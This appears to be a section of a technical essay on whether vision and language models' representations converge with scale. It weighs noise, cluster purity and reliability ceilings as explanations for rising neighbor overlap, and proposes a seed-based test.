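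Shuffling captions tests whether two particular models share structure, not whether a new model would follow the trend. Testing that requires resampling the models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this with a bootstrap over 23 language models, which form 207 pairs from different families. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of models at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and fits the trend again each time. At 87% of the models' depth, chance-corrected neighbor overlap rose with parameter count. But the 95% interval for the rise per tenfold increase in parameters ran from 0.006 to 0.113, so the trend could be strong or almost absent.

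Hoy and colleagues treated each family of vision models as a single observation. In their galaxy data, a fitted linear map made the trend with size steeper in all five families. If the map were equally likely to make the trend steeper or shallower, this would happen with probability 1/32, or about 3%, which is the lowest probability such a test can give with five families.

### Changing one factor at a time

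Most of a transformer's parameters are in its layers, and their number is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. One therefore can't enlarge a standard transformer without making it wider or deeper. The DINOv2 family shows how closely the quantities go together:

| DINOv2 model | Width | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 12 | 22 million |
| Base | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
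| Large | 1,024 | 24 | 300 million |
| Giant | 1,536 | 40 | 1.1 billion |

The logarithms of width and parameter count have a correlation of 0.99 across these four models, so a regression that includes both can barely separate their effects. Training data need not increase with size, but developers often train their larger models on at least as much data as their smaller ones.

Bangachev and colleagues tried to separate the factors statistically. They took 30 sets of embeddings of captioned photographs, which make 435 pairs, and predicted each pair's similarity from the two models' size, depth, width, type, training data and year of release. They used the middle layer of each language model, so a search over layers could not favor deep models. Pairs were more similar when the smaller of their two training sets was larger, for both text and images. This suggests that the amount of training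 data matters, but it doesn't show how much, because the predictors are strongly correlated and ridge regression tends to spread an effect across correlated predictors.

Their experiment with single words isolates the effect of data better. They ordered common English words by frequency and measured neighbor overlap between language models and text-embedding models in groups of 500 words. Overlap was higher for more frequent words. The models are the same for every group, so their size, width and depth can't explain the difference. The result held when they used only words that are a single token in every model, and when they used only one part of speech. However, the experiment compares words rather than models, and both models in each pair are text models.

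Yu and colleagues examined model size and training data separately for vision models. Their regression measure of similarity between models rose with parameter count within each architecture, and also with the amount of training data.

For cross-modal pairs, the Pythia language models in Kutlu's study come closest to a controlled test of size, because they all trained on the same text. But Kutlu measured CKA, and none of these studies reports the same test with neighbor overlap. Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved during training, so one could measure how overlap with an image model changes as a language model of fixed size, width and depth processes more text.

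## Whether larger models simply have cleaner local structure

Tracking a Pythia model through training could show that its overlap with an image model rises, but not why. There are three likely explanations, and only one requires larger models to agree on anything new.

Larger models may encode the same relations as smaller models but with smaller random errors. They may instead have tighter clusters, so that more of the nearest neighbors of a dog image are other dog images. Two such models would share more neighbors even if they ranked the dog images differently. Or larger models may encode the same fine distinctions, such as which dogs are in the same pose, where smaller models missed them or drew them differently.

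### Less noise

The signal-and-noise formula for embedding dimension also shows how much noise alone can do. In the earlier example, 10 shared directions and 1,000 directions of private noise with variance 0.1 gave a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' squared distances. Halving the noise variance to 0.05 in both models raises the correlation to

$$\frac{10}{10+1000\times 0.05^2}=0.8$$

The shared directions are exactly the same as before. A rough calculation (not from the papers) for a typical item in a gallery of 1,024 gives the effect on neighbor overlap:

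| Noise variance | Correlation of squared distances | Overlap at k = 10 | Overlap at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The 2024 cross-modal scores on WIT-1024 all lie between 0 and 0.16, so a modest drop in noise could produce a rise as large as the one Huh and colleagues found.

If only the language model gets cleaner, the correlation soon levels off. Halving its noise raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.63, and halving it again raises it to 0.69. The correlation can never exceed 0.71, because the image model's noise doesn't change. Less noise therefore predicts a plateau when increasingly better language models are compared with the same image model, and Koepke and colleagues found one with DINOv2.

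In this formula, "noise" is anything in one model that the other doesn't share. It could be random error that would change if one retrained the model, or stable structure that only one model has, such as a language model's sensitivity to wording.

### Tighter clusters

Neighbor purity is the share of an item's nearest neighbors that belong to its own category. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) measured it four years before the Platonic paper. It compared layers within a network using the same formula as mutual k-NN overlap, with Euclidean distance, then replaced one of the two layers with the class labels, which turns the score into purity. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) used purity to find where in a transformer the embeddings reflect meaning.

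Purity can raise overlap by itself. Suppose that each category has m items, that the models have purities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and that they agree on nothing except the categories. If the categories are large enough to supply the neighbors, the expected overlap is

$$k\left[\frac{p_A\,p_B}{m-1}+\frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{n-m}\right]$$

The first term covers neighbors from the item's own category, and the second covers neighbors from other categories. With 64 categories of 16 items and k = 10, raising both purities from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the overlap from 0.17 to 0.54. In a gallery a thousand times larger, the same improvement increases it only from 0.00016 to 0.00051.

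### What would tell the explanations apart

Changing the neighborhood size, the gallery or the number of items per category should affect the gain from scale differently under each explanation:

| | k = 100 instead of 10 | A million items instead of a thousand, k = 10 | One item per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | Larger gain in points, smaller as a ratio | Smaller gain in points, larger as a ratio | Gain remains |
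| Tighter clusters | Gain shrinks if k exceeds the category size | Smaller gain in points, similar ratio | Gain disappears |
| New fine agreement | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | Gain remains only for distinctions between categories |

The simplest noise model predicts that the score rises by more points at k = 100 than at k = 10, but Gröger and colleagues found a flatter curve at k = 100. Tighter clusters would explain this if the categories in WIT-1024 are small, since an item in a category of 16 can have at most 15 of its 100 neighbors from that category. New agreement between models on fine structure would also explain it. So would noise in models whose broad clusters are already far apart, because the noise would then only rearrange items inside each cluster.

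Koepke and colleagues saw no trend at k = 10 in the million-item gallery, which is evidence against much new agreement at the finest level. To distinguish less noise from tighter clusters, one would need the ratio of a strong model's score to a weak model's in both galleries, which is hard to read from the published plots.

Less noise should also make distances agree better. You et al. found that the trend with language-model size weakened once they required shared neighbors to lie at similar distances. This counts against the noise explanation but doesn't refute it, because if a language model becomes less noisy while the image model stays the same, near neighbors may move closer in only one model, which would increase the mismatch in distances.

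### Does less noise count as convergence?

There is a good argument that cleaner local structure counts as convergence. Statisticians say that an estimate converges when its error around a fixed value shrinks. Similarly, one of the 2024 arguments for convergence is that a larger model gets closer to the best representation for its objective. In the example above, the two models' distances do become more alike, and without noise they would be identical.

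Bangachev and colleagues interpret the trend using a theory in which each item has a short list of attributes, and its embedding is the sum of one direction per attribute plus noise. An item's list is the same for all models, but the directions and the strength of each attribute can vary. Stronger models usually have more or better-filtered training data, which reduces the noise. They prove that when noise and interference between attributes are small enough, an item's neighbors are approximately the items that share more than a certain number of attributes with it. Larger distances can still differ between models, because models may weight the attributes differently.

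The argument against calling this convergence is that the smaller models already had the shared relations. Many readers take "convergence" to mean that models come to represent the world in the same way, but here they only represent the same relations with less noise. Removing noise also doesn't guarantee that models end up with the same representations. If each model has stable structure of its own, the similarity score rises but levels off below 1.

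If similarity rises with scale because larger models have less noise, I would accept calling this "convergence" if a paper also estimates the limit that similarity approaches as noise falls. A limit near 1 would support the Platonic hypothesis, while a limit of 0.3 would mean that models are getting better at representing things that are mostly different. If similarity rises because larger models form tighter clusters, "convergence" seems too strong. Two models that both group dogs with dogs do agree about something, but "larger models separate categories more cleanly" describes it better.

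### Neighbor lists with and without siblings

Koepke and colleagues tested how the number of images per class affects overlap between vision models, using the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet validation set. With one image per class, pairs of models overlapped by 0.48 to 0.68, almost the same range as on WIT-1024. With twenty images per class, they overlapped by 0.73 to 0.82. Overlap between vision models stayed flat from about 1,000 to 49,000 images, so gallery size doesn't explain the increase.

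Their explanation is that when an image has siblings (other images of its class), its ten nearest neighbors in every model are siblings. Without siblings, the score depends on subtler comparisons between images of different classes, and it then varies with the size and family of the models being compared.

Siblings can explain only part of the high scores. An image in a class of twenty has 19 siblings, and if each model's ten neighbors were drawn from them at random, the two sets would overlap by 10/19, or 0.53, on average. The measured overlap is well above that, so the models also agree on which siblings are closest.

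These results are evidence that tighter clusters aren't the main reason larger vision models overlap more. If larger models scored higher because their lists contain more siblings, the differences between pairs should be small when there are no siblings. Instead, the range across pairs is about twice as wide without them (0.20 against 0.09). The pairs differ in family as well as size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Even without siblings, the images also still fall into broader categories, since about 120 of the ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

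The test is less informative for cross-modal pairs. Their overlap stayed far below that of vision pairs in both settings, and Koepke and colleagues don't report whether the number of siblings affects how cross-modal overlap changes with language-model quality.

### Same-modality ceilings

If random error in the models made image and text models disagree, it should also make two models of the same modality disagree. Koepke and colleagues therefore used the agreement between good models of the same modality as a ceiling and compared cross-modal agreement with it.

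They gave DINOv2-base the ImageNet pictures and gave 12 language models descriptions written by Gemini, ranging from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. They computed ordinary RSA as well as RSA within each class, averaged over classes. This average shows whether the models arrange the pictures within a class, such as one breed, in similar ways.

Six language models from different families agreed on this within-class ordering at 0.94 to 0.98. Vision models agreed on the ordering of all pairs at about 0.95 within a family, and at about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Cross-modal agreement fell short of the vision ceiling by an amount that depended on the score:

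| Score | Cross-modal agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA within classes | 77–85% |
| RSA over all pairs | 51–58% |

Descriptions longer than 100 to 250 words did not narrow the gap further. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine structure consistently but organize it differently.

The middle row doesn't fit this conclusion well. Ordering pictures within a class is a finer task than ordering all pairs, yet cross-modal agreement comes closer to the ceiling within classes, possibly because vision models agree less with each other there, which would lower the ceiling and raise the percentage.

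Agreement can move closer to its ceiling even as it falls. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) trained models to make neural representations from different subjects more alike. Agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the gap between agreement and ceiling shrank by 0.057 because the ceiling fell further. A ratio to the ceiling misleads in the same way whenever the ceiling falls faster than agreement, so papers should report the ceiling along with the ratio.

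The same-modality ceiling may also be too high a standard, because two language models given the same description share wording and omissions that an image model doesn't. For this reason, Kutlu compares language models only on different captions of the same scene. The effect of sharing text may be small. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that using the same sentences for two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, raised their agreement by only 0.035. But its sentences were not image captions, and it measured a different kind of agreement.

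Kutlu's correction for caption noise leaves a much smaller gap, at least in CKA. On captioned photographs, DINOv2-giant's corrected agreement with three language models of about 7 billion parameters was 0.058 (95% interval 0.045 to 0.072) below its agreement with the most similar vision model from another family. Kutlu had decided in advance to count the gap as genuine only if the whole interval exceeded 0.05, so the result was inconclusive.

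### Where the shared structure lies

CKA probably comes closest to the ceiling because it gives most of its weight to a few directions. In terms of principal directions, CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda^A_i\,\hat\lambda^B_j\,(u^A_i\cdot u^B_j)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of the items' positions along a model's i-th principal direction, scaled to length 1, and $\hat\lambda_i$ is the variance along that direction divided by the square root of the sum of the squared variances. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both models, agreement along it counts a hundred times as much.

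Koepke and colleagues used this to find out which directions images and text share. They took 5,000 ImageNet pictures with 500-word descriptions, kept only the top few principal directions of DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B, and computed RSA. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. The top three accounted for 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, but 80% of the weight in CKA. With the other language models, agreement also nearly always peaked at three directions.

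They argue that the remaining directions are not noise. As they added directions, each model's ordering got closer to the ordering in its full embedding. But this would happen even if the directions were noise, because the full embedding includes them. Comparing models of the same modality gives better evidence. Adding the remaining directions lowered agreement by only 0.02 for a pair of vision models and 0.003 for a pair of language models. Independent random errors would have lowered it much more.

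Random error in the models therefore can't explain the whole gap between images and text. Stable differences in what pictures and descriptions contain, or in how models organize them, must account for much of it. But the convergence claim is about how the gap changes with scale, not how large it is. A language model could become less noisy, and so overlap more with DINOv2, even if the stable differences stayed the same.

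### Are larger models actually cleaner?

The evidence is mixed, and little of it uses neighbor overlap between images and text.

The word-frequency experiment by Bangachev and colleagues supports the noise explanation. Overlap between text models fell roughly linearly with one over the square root of a word's frequency. Random error in an average also scales with one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

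They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Overlap was usually higher between these sparse features than between the original embeddings, especially across modalities. The original embeddings therefore already shared some structure that something else had masked. But keeping only the strongest few features might also sort items into tighter clusters, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

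Kutlu's results show how much of the difference between models can come from reliability, here meaning how consistently a model represents different captions of one scene. On captioned photographs, the raw CKA of 11 language models with DINOv2-giant ranged from 0.273 to 0.517. After correction, it ranged only from 0.638 to 0.672. On video clips, the correction narrowed the range less, from 0.170 to 0.116. (The BLOOM models scored lower throughout, and these ranges leave them out.)

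Larger models were not always more reliable, however. Among the Pythia models, raw CKA fell by 0.022 on photographs and 0.016 on clips for every tenfold increase in parameters, largely because reliability fell. Corrected CKA rose with size on photographs but fell very slightly on clips. At least for CKA and these captions, the larger Pythia models are less clean.

Preprocessing can also decide whether larger models look cleaner. Shi and colleagues compared five sizes of BLOOMZ with vision models at mid depth on WIT-1024. Neighbor overlap rose with model size (average rank correlation 0.84) when they cut off extreme entries, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell with size (correlation −0.92) when they only scaled the embeddings to length 1. The larger models evidently contain structure that matches the images better, but something else in their embeddings hides it when the extreme entries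 are left in.

Shi and colleagues also compared copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They increased the gallery from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs and kept k fixed. With each tenfold increase in gallery size, overlap between the copies stayed nearly constant, while overlap fell to about 62% of its previous value between vision models and to about 27% between vision and language models.

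If the copies differed by random jitter in each embedding, their overlap should have fallen too, because the jitter would matter more as neighbors got closer together. The stable overlap suggests that retraining shifts the whole arrangement of embeddings smoothly, so that nearby items move together. The experiment included only four such pairs, all of one small size, but it is a reason not to model every difference between language models as independent noise.

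### The missing test

Nobody seems to have tested whether cross-modal neighbor overlap still rises with scale once each model's purity and reliability are held fixed.

Holding purity fixed is the easier part. One could use ImageNet pictures with detailed descriptions and include only one image per class, so that neighbors from the same class cannot increase the overlap. With twenty images per class, one could calculate the overlap expected from each model's purity and check whether the measured overlap rises faster than the expected overlap. The test should also use broader categories, such as all dogs.

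For reliability, one needs several copies of each language model, trained from different seeds. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes the standard correction. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between repeated measurements of each model, then two models with the same underlying structure can agree only up to

$$\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

Dividing the observed agreement by this ceiling gives the corrected agreement. In the noise example, retrained copies of each model would agree at 0.5 before the noise falls and at 0.8 afterwards, which sets the ceilings at 0.5 and 0.8. The observed agreement equals the ceiling both times, so the corrected agreement stays at 1, correctly showing that the shared structure hasn't changed. Dividing by a low ceiling magnifies errors. A corrected value above 1 means the assumptions are wrong.

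The square-root rule applies to correlations, not to neighbor overlap. A workable alternative is to add random noise to the larger language models until their retrained copies overlap only as much as copies of the smallest model do, and then measure the overlap with the image model again. If the trend disappears, the larger models' lower noise is enough to explain it. If the trend remains when there is only one image per class, larger models must share something more with the image model. The image model can stay the same because its noise affects every comparison.

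Some of the necessary models already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, and *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses them to study how similar the runs are at each size. The largest model has only 410 million parameters, so one would first have to check that overlap with an image model rises at all over this range. Random noise may also imitate the smooth differences between retrained copies poorly, so one should repeat the test at several gallery sizes.
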